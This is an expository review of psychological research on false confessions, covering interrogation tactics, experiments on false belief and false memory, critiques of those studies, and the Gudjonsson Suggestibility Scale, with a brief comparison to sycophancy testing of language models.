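Russano, Meissner and colleagues (2005), in *Investigating True and False Confessions Within a Novel Experimental Paradigm*, ran an experiment with 330 students. Each student was told to solve some problems alone and others with a partner, who was secretly working for the experimenters. In half of the sessions, the partner asked for help with a problem they were supposed to solve alone, and a student who helped was guilty of cheating. In the other half, the partner did not ask for help, so the student was innocent. The experimenter then separated the two, accused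 the student of cheating and asked for a signed confession.

The interrogation had four versions. In one, the experimenter offered excuses for the cheating (minimization). In another, the experimenter promised leniency outright. A third used both tactics, and the fourth used neither.

| Interrogation | Guilty students who confessed | Innocent students who confessed | Diagnosticity |
|---|---|---|---|
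| Neither tactic | 46% | 6% | 7.7 |
| Promise of leniency | 72% | 14% | 5.1 |
| Minimization | 81% | 18% | 4.5 |
| Both | 87% | 43% | 2.0 |

Diagnosticity is the rate of true confessions divided by the rate of false ones. For the plain request, it is 46 ÷ 6, or 7.7. Interrogators like the tactics because each got more confessions out of the guilty, but each increased false confessions by a larger factor. Adding a promise to minimization raised true confessions by only 6 percentage points and false ones by 25.

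Multiplying the odds of guilt before a confession by the diagnosticity ratio gives the odds of guilt after it. If half the people police accuse are guilty, a confession made in response to a plain request is true 88% of the time, while a confession obtained with both tactics is true 67% of the time. If only a quarter are guilty, these figures fall to 72% and 40%, so most confessions obtained with both tactics would be false.

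The exact ratios are uncertain because each group had only about 40 students. At that size, 6% is two or three people, and a couple more false confessions would have lowered the 7.7 considerably. Cheating experiments are also hard to interpret because many students refuse to cheat. In one later study, only 57 of 87 students helped their partner. If researchers drop those who refused, the "guilty" group consists of people who go along with requests, who are presumably easier to talk into signing. A re-analysis that included those who refused found a smaller difference between guilty and innocent participants, but there was still a difference.

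### Putting 29 experiments together

*Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 experiments in which the researchers knew who was guilty, and compared accusatorial tactics with two alternatives. *Direct questioning* means asking people whether they did it, or asking them to sign a confession. *Information gathering* means building rapport and asking people for their account, without presuming guilt. Police in Britain use a version of information gathering called PEACE.

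The results are odds ratios, so 1 means no difference between two methods, and 3 means three times the odds of a confession, not three times as many confessions. If 10% of innocent people confess when asked a direct question, the odds are 1 to 9, and tripling them gives 3 to 9, which is 25%. If 40% confess when asked directly, tripling the odds gives 67%.

| Comparison, innocent people only | Odds ratio for a false confession | 95% confidence interval |
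|---|---|---|
| All accusatorial tactics against direct questioning | 3.03 | 1.83 to 5.02 |
| All accusatorial tactics against information gathering | 4.41 | 1.77 to 10.97 |
| False evidence against direct questioning | 2.98 | 1.59 to 5.59 |
| False evidence against information gathering | 4.47 | 1.46 to 13.68 |
| Minimization against information gathering | about 4 | about 1.2 to 12.5 |
| Minimization against direct questioning | no significant difference | |

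Accusatorial tactics did not significantly increase true confessions compared with direct questioning. Information gathering did, with an odds ratio of 2.43, and it didn't increase false confessions. This evidence suggests that police could give up accusation without getting fewer true confessions, at least with students.

The figures for individual tactics are much less certain than the overall ones. Catlin and colleagues also used indirect evidence, estimating how two tactics compare with each other from experiments that compared each with direct questioning. The direct and indirect estimates for individual tactics often disagreed. Only one experiment directly compared false evidence with information gathering. Police officers questioned 234 men in that experiment, and none of the innocent men confessed under any method. The ratio of 4.47 therefore comes mostly from indirect evidence.

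Kassin and colleagues quote an odds ratio of 2.61 for minimization against direct questioning, from a 2023 version of the same review. The published review does not list that comparison among its significant effects. Only two of its experiments made the comparison directly. Minimization tripled false confessions in the 2005 cheating experiment but made no significant difference in the other, a dissertation.

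Results also varied widely between experiments. When researchers accused 55 students of breaking a lamp, nobody confessed, even after a false eyewitness claimed to have seen it. People can much more easily doubt whether they brushed a key than whether they broke a lamp. Catlin and colleagues also found signs that researchers had left small or null results unpublished, which would make the overall odds ratio of 3.03 too high.

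### Why innocent people may let their guard down

American police must tell suspects in custody that they have the right to remain silent and to have a lawyer, known as their *Miranda* rights. About 80% of suspects waive these rights. Kassin and Norwick (2004) staged a mock theft to test whether innocence makes people more likely to waive them. They found that 81% of innocent participants signed the waiver, compared with 36% of guilty ones. Most innocent participants signed even when the interrogator seemed hostile and closed-minded. When asked why, most said they had done nothing wrong or had nothing to hide.

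Waiving one's rights removes the easiest way to avoid an interrogation. The same confidence may also make confession itself seem less dangerous. In the inequality above, a person who trusts the truth to come out will put *r* close to zero, since he thinks a confession will hardly affect whether a court convicts him. Jeffrey Deskovic spent 16 years in prison for a rape and murder before DNA cleared him. He said of his confession, "I thought it was all going to be O.K. in the end."

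Perillo and Kassin (2011) tested whether innocent people confess because they expect evidence to clear them later. They used the *bluff*, in which an interrogator claims that evidence exists but not that it incriminates the suspect. For example, a detective might say that a laboratory is testing a sample. Reassuring innocent suspects in this way may give them less reason to hold out, though the tactic looks fair because it ought to frighten only the guilty.

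In two experiments, with 79 and 44 students, innocent students were more likely to confess to crashing a computer after hearing that it had recorded their keystrokes. In a third experiment, with 72 students, innocent students were more likely to confess to cheating if the experimenter mentioned a camera whose recording could be checked later. However, Wilford and Wells used a similar bluff about camera footage and found no effect on confessions, so the finding needs more replication.

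Innocent people may also be less able to resist confessing because they start out calmer. Kassin and colleagues report that innocent students show weaker physical stress reactions than guilty ones when first accused of cheating. In an experiment with 296 students, Guyll and colleagues found signs that a stronger physical reaction helped people resist confessing. The calm may not last, since another experiment found the strongest reactions in innocent students whom the interrogator had confronted with false evidence.

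### From a small admission to a full one

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person increasingly painful electric shocks. The shocks were fake, but participants thought they were real, and 65% continued to the maximum of 450 volts. Kassin and colleagues compare this with police interrogation, where an authority figure also isolates people, misleads them about what is going on and gradually demands more of them. The gradual increase matters because few people would deliver 450 volts if the experimenter asked for it at once, and few innocent suspects would begin by dictating a detailed account of a murder.

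Minimization makes a first admission easier by letting a suspect admit to a lesser role. In the Central Park case, each boy said that others had led the attack, and each expected to go home afterwards. In another New York case, three boys confessed to lesser roles in the 1995 killing of a subway token clerk. One called himself a "watch out", another a "lookout" and the third a "backup". All three were innocent, and they spent 27 years in prison.

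If this account is right, later rounds are more dangerous than early ones because earlier admissions limit what the suspect can say, rather than because of fatigue. A suspect who has admitted being present can no longer say that he was at home, and the next demand builds on that admission. The same could in principle happen with a language model, because its earlier replies remain in the context.

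There is little direct evidence that the steps themselves produce false confessions. Most experiments ask people to sign one short statement, which leaves little room for escalation. Some of the 29 experiments recorded how many requests it took before people confessed, but Catlin and colleagues had too few comparisons to analyse these numbers. Normile and colleagues tested 314 students, using false evidence followed by minimization or the reverse. Innocent students confessed more often under both sequences than when the experimenter just asked them. This shows that the tactics matter, but not that they need to come in steps. The comparison with Milgram describes many interrogations well, but it hasn't been tested as an explanation of why people confess.

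### Can experiments on students explain what suspects do?

In *False Confessions*, a 2024 review in *Behavioral Sciences & the Law*, Welner, DeLisi and Janusewski object that this research bears little resemblance to police work. They are sympathetic to the Reid technique, and the Reid firm hosts a copy of their review on its website, although they declare no conflicts of interest.

Of the 29 experiments, 23 used students, who risked trouble with their university rather than decades in prison. Welner and colleagues argue that no experiment recreates the enormous pressure on a murder suspect *not* to confess. They also distinguish moral minimization, which makes the act seem understandable, from legal minimization, which suggests a lighter punishment. The Reid firm teaches the first and warns against the second. According to Welner and colleagues, no study has shown that moral minimization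 makes an innocent person confess to a major crime.

That last claim is probably true, but no ethics committee would approve an experiment that could refute it. The distinction between moral excuses and promises of leniency also matters less if suspects hear an excuse as a promise. In experiments by Kassin and McNall (1991), people read the transcript of a real murder interrogation. They expected a lower sentence when the detective had blamed the victim, much as they did when he had openly promised leniency. Luke and Alceste (2020) found that moral excuses lowered the sentences people expected even though readers did not think the detective had promised anything. These readers were not suspects, as Welner and colleagues point out about the 1991 study. But they had no reason for wishful thinking, which the Reid manual says is why suspects infer leniency.

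Welner and colleagues prefer evidence from real suspects, such as a survey of 249 inmates by Cleary and Bull (2021). The length and location of the interrogation didn't predict whether these inmates had made a full confession. Intending to confess beforehand was by far the best predictor, and multiplied the odds by about 32. This is useful evidence against the idea that interrogation alone produces most confessions, but we can learn little from it about false ones, because the survey didn't separate them from true ones and innocent people seldom arrive intending to confess. Inmates who had thought the police had no evidence were also less likely to confess, which suggests why lying about evidence might work.

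In a Scottish study, 33% of prisoners said they had made a false confession. More than 62% of them said their main reason was to cover for someone else, and only 4% said it was to end their contact with the police. Most of the offences were non-violent, so the motives might be different in murder cases. Welner and colleagues cite the survey as evidence against researchers who blame police pressure, but they also argue that prisoners' accounts of their own false confessions are unreliable.

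Proven cases best answer the objection about stakes because they show that innocent people do confess to murder. Christopher Tapp, for example, confessed after five polygraph examinations, each followed by false feedback, and spent 20 years in prison for a murder he did not commit. Welner and colleagues accept that false claims of a failed polygraph and explicit promises of leniency have led innocent people to confess. They reject many of the 125 cases that Drizin and Leo collected, saying that some involve guilty pleas or lesser admissions rather than confessions. Yet their standards for an undisputed false confession are almost the same as the four that Drizin and Leo used. They also note that police became more forceful as some long interrogations went on, so suspects may have confessed because of that force rather than the length of the interrogation.

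Proven cases of false confession leave out innocent people who were interrogated but did not confess. Studies of ordinary interrogations include them, but researchers rarely know who was guilty, and such studies are scarce. Of the 230 studies of false confessions that Farrugia catalogued, 130 were experiments, 89 were surveys and only 11 analysed real cases or interrogations.

A field study of convicted murderers and sexual offenders, which Welner and colleagues themselves cite, found that those who felt the police had treated them with respect were nearly six times as likely to have admitted the crime. This fits the experimental finding that information gathering gets more true confessions than direct questioning, although offenders who confessed may also have remembered the police more kindly.

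Catlin and colleagues offer some evidence that low stakes don't invalidate the experiments. Students in these studies don't feel free to leave, and their bodies show signs of stress. A version of the cheating procedure that added a threat of legal consequences produced a pattern of confessions similar to the original's.

Welner and colleagues are right that nobody should apply a laboratory figure such as 43% to murder suspects. Murder suspects have more to lose by confessing, which should reduce false confessions, but real interrogations also make denial far more unpleasant than a university would allow. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The experiments are much better evidence about which tactics make a confession less trustworthy, and their results on promises and false evidence match the proven cases. The evidence on moral minimization alone is weaker and does not support the strong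 claims on either side.

Recordings of interrogations could narrow the dispute, and 78% of police agencies in a recent American survey had a formal policy requiring them. With enough recordings, researchers could see what the interrogator said just before the first admission and how long the suspect had already held out, but they would still need independent proof of who was innocent.

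## How do people come to believe what they are accused of?

Some innocent suspects confess while knowing they are innocent, but others come to believe during the interrogation that they are guilty. Peter Reilly, who had found his mother beaten to death, at first denied hurting her. After hours of questioning and being told that he had failed an infallible polygraph, he said, "This test is giving me doubts right now." Hours later he said, "Well, it really looks like I did it." Later still he described slashing his mother's throat with a razor, and by then he had a vivid memory of doing it. Kassin and colleagues, who report these statements, add that he was cleared shortly after his conviction.

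In the middle statement, Reilly says that it looks as if he did it, which people don't normally say about something they remember doing. He was inferring from the evidence what he had done, much as a detective would, and the memory came only after he had reached his conclusion.

*Constructing Rich False Memories of Committing Crime* (Shaw and Porter, 2015) summarises an analysis of wrongful convictions that followed a similar order. Police presented supposedly undeniable evidence, and the suspects decided that they must have forgotten or repressed the crime. They then admitted that they might be guilty, and when the police pressed them, they began to produce details.

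A suspect can come to believe he committed a crime without having any memory of it. Interrogators confronted 14-year-old Michael Crowe with false evidence about his sister's murder, and he told them, "I'm not sure how I did it. All I know is I did it."

### When a missing memory stops counting as evidence

Having no memory of killing someone is normally an excellent reason to think you haven't. In *Innocent But Proven Guilty*, Nash and Wade (2008) describe a model by the psychologists Mazzoni, Kirsch and Loftus of how people respond to false claims about their past. In this model, people consider whether they would remember such an event. If they think they would, they take their lack of memory as evidence that it never happened and reject the claim. But if they come to think their memory is unreliable, they look for other evidence, such as what someone else says.

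In 1982, the psychologists Gisli Gudjonsson and James MacKeith argued that people make internalized false confessions when they develop *memory distrust*, meaning they doubt their own memory so much that they rely on what others say happened.

An interrogator only has to explain why a suspect is missing this one memory, not persuade him that his memory is generally bad. If the polygraph couldn't be wrong and Reilly remembered nothing, his memory had to be at fault. Four of the Beatrice Six, a group wrongly convicted of a murder in Nebraska, confessed. A police psychologist suggested to defendants in that case that they had repressed their memories of the crime. Once they accepted this, they could no longer treat remembering nothing as a sign of innocence.

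This kind of reasoning can be reasonable. Someone who sees a genuine recording of himself leaving the gas on should believe it, whatever he remembers. Reilly's was an extreme case of informational influence, and his reasoning went wrong mainly because he wrongly assumed that the test could not be mistaken.

A suspect's belief that he is guilty can become a false memory through *source confusion*, which means mistaking where a memory came from. Memories don't reliably show their origin, so people have to judge whether they experienced something, heard about it or imagined it. A mild everyday example is remembering that you locked the front door when you had only meant to. A suspect who believes he is guilty has a strong reason to picture the crime when the police keep asking how he did it. He may later recall what he pictured without any sense that he made it up.

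### The forbidden key

*The Social Psychology of False Confessions* (Kassin and Kiechel, 1996) reported the first experiment in which researchers accused people of pressing a forbidden key. Kassin and Kiechel told 75 students not to touch the ALT key during a reaction-time task on a computer. After a minute the computer crashed, as planned, and the experimenter accused the student of pressing the key. All the students were innocent, and all denied it at first.

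The experimenters made the typing task either fast or slow, because people are less sure of what their fingers did when they type in a hurry. A second person, secretly working for the experimenters, said either that she had seen the student hit the key or that she had not. Her false claim to have seen it served as false evidence.

Kassin and Kiechel separately measured whether students signed a confession, believed it, and invented details. The experimenter first asked each student to sign a confession to hitting the key and causing the crash. Outside the laboratory, another accomplice, who had apparently overheard, asked what had happened. Students counted as believing the confession if they told this person that they had caused the crash. The researchers also looked for invented details that fitted the belief.

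*Individual differences and false confessions* (Horselenberg, Merckelbach and Josephs, 2003) gives the rates of signing and believing for each version. The last column is the rate of believing divided by the rate of signing, and assumes that everyone who believed the accusation also signed.

| Task | Witness claimed to see it | Signed | Believed | Believers as a share of signers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
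| Slow | No | 35% | 0% | 0% |
| Fast | No | 65% | 12% | 18% |
| Slow | Yes | 89% | 44% | 49% |
| Fast | Yes | 100% | 65% | 65% |

In the slow version without a witness, a third of the students signed the confession but none believed it, so those confessions were purely compliant. Adding the witness raised the share of students who believed it by 44 percentage points in the slow version and 53 in the fast one, whereas the faster pace raised it by only 12 points without a witness and 21 with one. The false evidence also led more students to sign, and about half or more of those who signed after hearing the witness seem to have believed what they were signing. The pooled estimate by Catlin and colleagues, that false evidence triples the odds of a false confession, doesn't reflect this effect on belief because it counts only confessions.

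Across all four versions, 9% of the students invented details, compared with 69% who signed a confession and 28% who believed they were guilty. Students were more likely to invent details after the fast task with a witness than after the slow task without one.

These students lost nothing by confessing, and it is easy to believe you pressed the wrong key. To address the first problem, Horselenberg and colleagues told 34 students that anyone who signed a confession would lose 80% of their fee, leaving $2 instead of $10. This time the forbidden key was SHIFT, and the experimenter herself claimed to have seen the student press it. If a student refused to sign, she asked again. She then left the student alone for five minutes to think about what had happened, after which an accomplice came in and asked about it.

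Even so, 27 students (82%) signed, 14 (42%) said they were fully responsible and 19 (58%) gave details of when, why and how they had hit the key. Horselenberg and colleagues apparently calculated these percentages out of 33 students. They call the rates somewhat higher than those in the original experiment, despite the money, but the averages they use for comparison include students who heard no witness. Their own students all faced a supposed witness and had to type as quickly as possible, so the bottom row of the table is a fairer comparison. In that group, 100% signed and 65% believed they had hit the key. Losing money may therefore have deterred some students, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to be sure.

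The jump in invented details, from 9% to 58%, probably has a simpler cause, the wording of the question. Kassin and Kiechel told students to try to recall how the crash had happened, while Horselenberg and colleagues asked what *could* have happened. Anyone can answer the second question with a guess. More students gave details than accepted full responsibility, so some were describing how they might have done something they weren't sure they had done. Police who ask a suspect how the crime might have happened can likewise get a detailed story even if the suspect remembers nothing.

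### Showing people a video of something they didn't do

A student accused of hitting a key has at least seen the computer crash. Nash and Wade wanted an accusation supported only by false evidence. They filmed students answering quiz questions and betting fake money on their answers. The students were supposed to take money from the bank when a green tick appeared on the screen and pay money back when a red cross appeared.

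Two or three hours later, the experimenter told each student that the video showed them taking money when they should have returned it. Half the students only heard about the video. The others watched a clip of themselves in which Nash and Wade had digitally replaced the green tick with a red cross, so an honest withdrawal looked like a theft. The experimenter asked the students to sign a confession, which would cost them their £6 payment. Students who refused would have to see the professor in charge, who would decide whether to pay them.

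While the student waited afterwards, an accomplice posing as another participant started a conversation and secretly recorded it. Two trained observers read the transcripts without knowing which students had seen the clip. They counted "I took money when I was supposed to give it back" as full belief and "I think I messed up his experiment" as partial belief.

The second experiment repeated the procedure with a less believable accusation, that the student had taken money on three occasions. Each experiment had 30 students, 15 in each group.

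| | Signed | Fully believed | Partly believed | Did not believe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One theft, told about the video | 15 | 9 | 1 | 5 |
| One theft, saw the video | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Three thefts, told about the video | 14 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Three thefts, saw the video | 14 | 11 | 2 | 2 |

Almost all the students signed, whatever the evidence, so the effect of the video can be seen in what they believed but not in whether they signed. When the accusation became harder to accept, the number who fully believed they had done it fell from nine to two among students who had only heard about the video, though seven others still thought they might have done it. Among students who had seen the video, the number who fully believed it didn't fall.

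The groups were small, and the two experiments gave somewhat different results. The clip significantly increased belief in the first experiment only when full and partial belief were counted together, and in the second only for full belief. Neither experiment included a group that was accused without any mention of a video, so Nash and Wade acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the high confession rate came from the video and how much from the gambling task itself.

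In the waiting room, the accomplice asked one student whether she remembered taking the money. She answered, "No, but I've looked at the video, and it's kind of quite clear." Like Michael Crowe, she believed she had done it but had no memory of it. Only three of the 60 students described as fact how they had come to take the money, and all three had seen the video.

A student might admit fault to a stranger without believing it, perhaps to avoid an argument or to stay consistent with the form they had just signed. Nash and Wade suggest that later studies look for signs of belief in people's actions as well as their words. But many students were astonished when the experimenter told them the truth, and one said, "I really thought I did that!"

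Across both experiments, 52 of the 60 students signed at the first request, so there was little resistance to wear down. Of the eight who refused, six signed at the second request, after the experimenter added that the professor would probably refuse to pay them.

### What repetition adds

Belief can form quickly, but false memories seem to take more effort to produce. In an experiment by Zaragoza and Mitchell (1996), people watched a video of a burglary and then answered questions that contained false details, some mentioned once and others three times. People were more likely to say they remembered seeing a detail in the video if it had been mentioned three times. Repetition makes a detail familiar, and people can easily mistake that familiarity for a sign that they saw it.

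Repeated imagining has a similar effect. Nash and Wade cite an experiment by Goff and Roediger (1998) in which people who imagined an action three or five times were more likely to remember doing it than people who imagined it once. Nash and Wade suspect that their students would have been prone to false memories if they had been given more time and told to imagine the theft, but ethical concerns prevented them from testing this.

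Interrogators can also make people invent details. In other experiments, Zaragoza's group pressed witnesses to answer questions about events that were not in a film they had watched, and some later remembered their made-up answers as part of the film. This may be more dangerous than feeding someone a detail, because people draw on their own experience when they invent an answer, so the answer fits that experience well.

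Garry and Wade (2005) found that written descriptions of a false childhood event produced more false memories than doctored photographs did. One possible reason is that a photograph shows people what the scene looked like, while a description leaves them to imagine it. If so, convincing fake evidence might be the best way to make someone believe an accusation, but a poor way to make them remember doing what they are accused of.

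Shaw and Porter combined all of these methods. They sent questionnaires to the parents or other caregivers of 126 Canadian students, asking about emotional events in the students' early teens. They used the replies to choose 60 students who had never had any contact with the police. Each student came for three interviews of about 40 minutes, roughly a week apart.

The interviewer asked about two events, one real and one invented, and said the caregiver had reported both. For half of the students, the invented event was a theft, an assault or an assault with a weapon that had brought them into contact with the police between the ages of 11 and 14. For the other half, it was an injury, a dog attack or losing a lot of money. To make the invented event convincing, she always began with the real one, and she included the student's home town and the name of a friend from that time in the false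 story.

In the first interview, nobody could remember the false event. The interviewer was sympathetic but seemed disappointed, and said that most people can recover lost memories if they try hard enough. She guided the students through imagining the scene and told them to picture it every night at home. In all three interviews she kept asking "what else?" and left long silences, which students often filled with more details. If they asked whether a detail was right, she said it sounded like what their parents had described.

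By the third interview, Shaw and Porter classified 70% of the students accused of a crime as having a false memory of committing it.

Unlike signing a confession, false memory seems to build up over repeated sessions. But Shaw and Porter had no group that went through three interviews without the imagination exercises, or that did the exercises only once. Their participants experienced repetition, imagination, social pressure and a week of thinking about the event between interviews in combination, so the experiment can't show which of these produced the false memories.

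The interviews also only loosely resemble police questioning. The interviewer was friendly and the students were not in trouble. The supposed crime was years old, so it was easier to believe they had forgotten it than if they had been accused of a murder last week. On the other hand, the interviews lasted only about two hours in total, and a detective can apply stronger pressure.

### How many of those students remembered a crime?

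The 70% figure drew wide attention, and other memory researchers thought it suspiciously high. Wade, Garry and Pezdek (2017), in *De-constructing rich false memories of committing crime*, compared it with the pooled results of Scoboria and colleagues (2017), who had classified 423 reports from earlier studies of implanted memories using one system. Only 22% of the reports met the criteria for a full or robust false memory.

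Shaw and Porter described their criteria as conservative because a student had to meet six of them. Among other things, the student had to repeat key false details from the interviewer, including the place and the friend's name, and give at least ten details in total, more than the interviewer had supplied. The student must not have talked to their caregivers about the questionnaire. At the end, the student also had to say they had believed the event really happened and that they had forgotten it.

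This last question is about belief. The criteria treated giving details as a sign of remembering, but someone who trusts his parents' account and obligingly speculates about it for three weeks could also give ten details. Lindsay and colleagues found in 2004 that people rated their false memories as similar to real ones, but did not rate events they merely believed in that way. This is a good reason to count false memories and false beliefs separately.

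Wade and colleagues had two trained judges, who did not know the purpose of the exercise, reclassify the same reports. Using Shaw and Porter's criteria, the judges got the same 70%. They then used two other schemes, which separate memory from belief.

| Scheme, applied to the 30 students accused of a crime | False memory | Belief or imagery without memory | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Porter | 21 | not separated | 9 |
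| Lindsay and colleagues | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Scoboria and colleagues | 8 | 13 | 9 |

Under these schemes, 26–30% of the students had a false memory of a crime, and another 43% believed it had happened or pictured it without remembering it. Together they make up about 70% of the students, so the disagreement is almost entirely about how to classify the second group.

To check that these schemes weren't simply stricter, Wade and colleagues asked more than 300 members of the public to read some of the reports that Shaw and Porter had classified as false memories. The readers rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that the student had an experience of remembering. In the first of two experiments, the average was 66 for reports that the judges had also called memories and 17 for those they had moved to the middle category. In the second, the averages were 52 and 22. The readers clearly saw a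 difference, although in the second experiment they were only moderately confident even about the reports that the judges had also called memories.

The recoding is convincing, but the new figures are less precise than they look. Nine students out of 30 gives a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 48%. Results from the two schemes also differed more for the 30 students with a non-criminal event, with six false memories under Lindsay's scheme and seven under Scoboria's, or eleven if partial memories count. The judges initially disagreed on one report in five.

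The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, reported that Brown and Heathers had also found statistical errors in the original paper while developing a method for detecting such errors. Shaw blamed imprecise rounding and missing spreadsheet cells, and prepared a correction. The errors did not affect the headline findings. Shaw and Porter had also stopped recruiting early because more students than they expected were forming false memories, and stopping when results look good can exaggerate an effect.

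The difference between 70% and 30% matters a lot for research on memory. It matters less for false confessions, because a suspect who believes he is guilty may, like Michael Crowe, confess without remembering the crime. Wade and colleagues agree that even the lower figure is a reason to worry about memories that first appear during questioning.

### Saying, believing and remembering

Kassin and Wrightsman distinguish compliant false confessions, made by people who know they are innocent, from internalized ones, made by people who don't. The experiments support dividing the second group into people who only believe they did it and people who also falsely remember doing it.

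| | How researchers test it | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Saying | Ask the person to sign or repeat the accusation | People sign for money, sleep or peace and quiet |
| Believing | Have someone apparently unconnected with the accuser ask what happened, or ask after revealing the deception | People may stick to their story to be consistent or save face |
| Remembering | Ask whether they recall the event itself, and have independent judges assess the account | People who only believe it can supply details when pressed |

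People can sign a confession without believing it, or believe it without remembering the act. A third of the students who did the slow key task with no witness signed, and none of them believed they were guilty. The student who had watched the doctored video believed the accusation but had no memory of the act. Signing, belief and false memory also depend on different things. Students signed in large numbers on almost any evidence, but full belief depended more on how good the evidence was, and most of the false memories came after repeated imagining.

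A police record usually shows only what the suspect said. Even a detailed confession doesn't prove that he remembers the crime, because he might have learned the details from the police or made them up under questioning. His wording can help a little in telling memory from inference. "I must have" and "it looks like" suggest inference, but if he later switches to "I remember", he may just have rehearsed the story more often.

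Ofshe and Leo, who proposed the term "persuaded" for these confessions in 1997, argued that the confessor often never fully accepts his guilt and soon stops believing in it. That makes sense if he inferred his guilt from what the police told him. Once he leaves the interrogation room, he no longer hears the evidence repeated, and other people may tell him it was false.

The experiments can't test whether the belief lasts, because researchers have to tell participants the truth at the end. In real cases, it sometimes does. In Iceland in the 1970s, six suspects falsely confessed to two assumed murders after long interrogations in solitary confinement. Five of them came to deeply distrust their memories and believed, for periods ranging from a month to several years, that they were guilty. Isolation may have prolonged the belief, since they had few chances to hear anyone contradict it, but six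 people in one investigation aren't enough to establish this.

The Beatrice Six had a different reason to keep believing they were guilty. Someone who has accepted that he repressed the memory of a murder can explain away any later doubt as more repression. DNA evidence exonerated the six after 20 years, but two of them still had vivid "memories" of the killing.

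## Do tests of suggestibility in people measure the same thing as pushback tests in models?

Police got confessions from four of the Beatrice Six but not from the other two. People differ in how easily they give in under questioning, and in the 1980s Gisli Gudjonsson developed the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale to measure this tendency. Gudjonsson (2021) recounts in *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* that the scale grew out of disputed confession cases. In part of the test, the examiner tells people that they have made mistakes, regardless of their answers. Researchers who study sycophancy do much the same to language models, so the two kinds of test might measure the same thing.

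### The Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale

The scale has two versions with different stories. In one, a thief robs a woman of her handbag on holiday in Spain. In the other, a couple save a neighbour's boy from a bicycle accident. The procedure is the same for both:

1. The interviewer slowly reads the story aloud. The bicycle story has 180 words and 40 details, according to *Interrogative suggestibility in the elderly*.
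2. The person repeats everything they can remember, and usually does so again about 50 minutes later.
3. The interviewer asks 20 questions about the story, of which 15 are misleading. Ten of these invite the person to agree with something false, and five offer a choice between two wrong answers. *Evaluating autobiographical skills and their relationship with suggestibility in children* gives the example "Did John grab the boy's arm or shoulder?"
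4. The interviewer firmly states that the person has made a number of errors and must try to be more accurate. Everyone hears this, however well they did.
5. The interviewer asks the same 20 questions again.

*Yield 1* is the number of misleading questions the person accepts the first time, and *Yield 2* is the number they accept after the criticism. *Shift* is the number of answers they change, out of all 20. The total score is Yield 1 plus Shift and ranges from 0 to 35.

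Here is an invented score sheet for two people:

| | Person A | Person B |
|---|---|---|
| Misleading questions accepted both times | 4 | 0 |
| Accepted, then rejected | 1 | 5 |
| Rejected, then accepted | 3 | 0 |
| Rejected both times | 7 | 10 |
| Neutral questions with a changed answer | 1 | 0 |
| **Yield 1** | 5 | 5 |
| **Yield 2** | 7 | 0 |
| **Shift** | 5 | 5 |
| **Total** | 10 | 10 |

Both people score 10, but the criticism made A less accurate and led B to correct every mistake. Shift counts changes in either direction, so you need to compare Yield 1 with Yield 2 to see whether the pressure did any harm.

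Real averages show the same problem. *Psychometric Properties of a German Online Version of the Gudjonsson Suggestibility Scale* (Hein, Scheuble and colleagues, 2021) lists results for 157 members of the British public. Their average Yield rose from 4.6 to 5.6 after the criticism, and their average Shift was 2.9. At most about two of those 2.9 changes can have been towards a misleading answer, because otherwise Yield would have risen by more than one point.

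Hein and colleagues gave the test online to 560 German students. Judging by the results for each question, students changed about 10% of their answers to misleading questions and 8% of their answers to neutral ones. Shift therefore seems to depend mostly on the criticism rather than on whether the question was misleading.

People who accept many misleading questions (Yield 1) are only somewhat more likely than others to change their answers when criticised (Shift). In Gudjonsson's early data, the correlation between the two scores was 0.24 for men and 0.15 for women, and neither was statistically significant. It was 0.35 in the German study.

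### Why people accept a misleading question

In 1986, Gudjonsson and Clark proposed a model of *interrogative suggestibility*, the tendency to accept what a questioner communicates during formal questioning and to answer accordingly. In their model, people are most suggestible when they are unsure of the answer, trust the questioner and think they ought to be able to answer.

Suppose a detective asks a witness whether the robber held the knife in his left or right hand, when there was no knife. If she clearly remembers his empty hands, she will say so. If she is unsure but suspects a trick, she can question whether there was a knife at all. If she is unsure and trusts the detective, she can still say "I don't know". But if she also feels that a good witness would remember, she may well pick a hand.

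Criticism may then make an unsure person doubt themselves more, but Hein and colleagues note that in this model it can also make a confident person search their memory harder, as B might have done.

Studies of confidence partly support the model. In the first study of the scale, people who were less confident in their answers accepted more misleading questions, with correlations of about −0.3 both before and after the criticism. Confidence was not significantly related to Shift. Gudjonsson, Giostra and Vagni (2026), in *How do omission and commission errors of trait memory distrust relate*, take this as a sign that Shift depends more on social pressure. Among the 229 Italians they tested, those who thought they were prone to remembering things that never happened had higher Yield scores but not significantly different Shift scores. However, Shift was related to how people rated their everyday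 memory, so doubt about one's memory may still contribute to it.

### Accepting and going along

Suggestibility involves accepting what the questioner says, whereas *compliance* is the tendency to go along with people for immediate gain or to avoid conflict, even without agreeing with them. Psychologists measure compliance with a separate questionnaire, the Gudjonsson Compliance Scale, which has 20 true-or-false statements such as "I give in easily to people when I am pressured".

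This resembles the distinction between internalized and compliant false confessions, but the Suggestibility Scale doesn't separate the two neatly. The interviewer never finds out whether people believe the answers they accept, and Kassin and colleagues report that Shift correlates with measures of compliance.

*The link between suggestibility, compliance, and false confessions* (Otgaar, Schell-Leugers and colleagues, 2021) describes a survey of 509 Icelandic prisoners. Those who said they had confessed falsely tended to be more compliant, while suggestibility was related specifically to internalized false confessions. This is roughly the pattern one would expect if the two traits lead to different kinds of confession.

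Otgaar and colleagues combined this kind of field research with laboratory experiments. In the field studies, people who had apparently made false confessions scored 1.09 standard deviations higher than others on suggestibility and 1.28 higher on compliance. In the experiments, the difference in suggestibility was only 0.33, and compliance had no significant effect. If scores in both groups follow a bell curve with the same spread, a randomly chosen false confessor would be more suggestible than a randomly chosen person from the other group 78% of the time in the field studies and 59% in the experiments, compared with 50% by chance.

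The true difference is hard to measure because researchers often can't tell whether a prisoner's supposedly false confession was really false. Another source of evidence is a set of 34 British convictions that rested mainly on confessions and that courts later overturned. In 24, the main problem was the suspect's mental vulnerability, and in 19 of those the appeal court singled out high suggestibility or compliance. But a suspect with ordinary scores would have had a weaker appeal, so these cases probably overstate how common high scores are among false confessors.

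The experiments may understate how much suggestibility affects false confessions. Horselenberg and colleagues found no link between suggestibility and signing a confession, but 82% of their students signed, so personality could make little difference to who signed.

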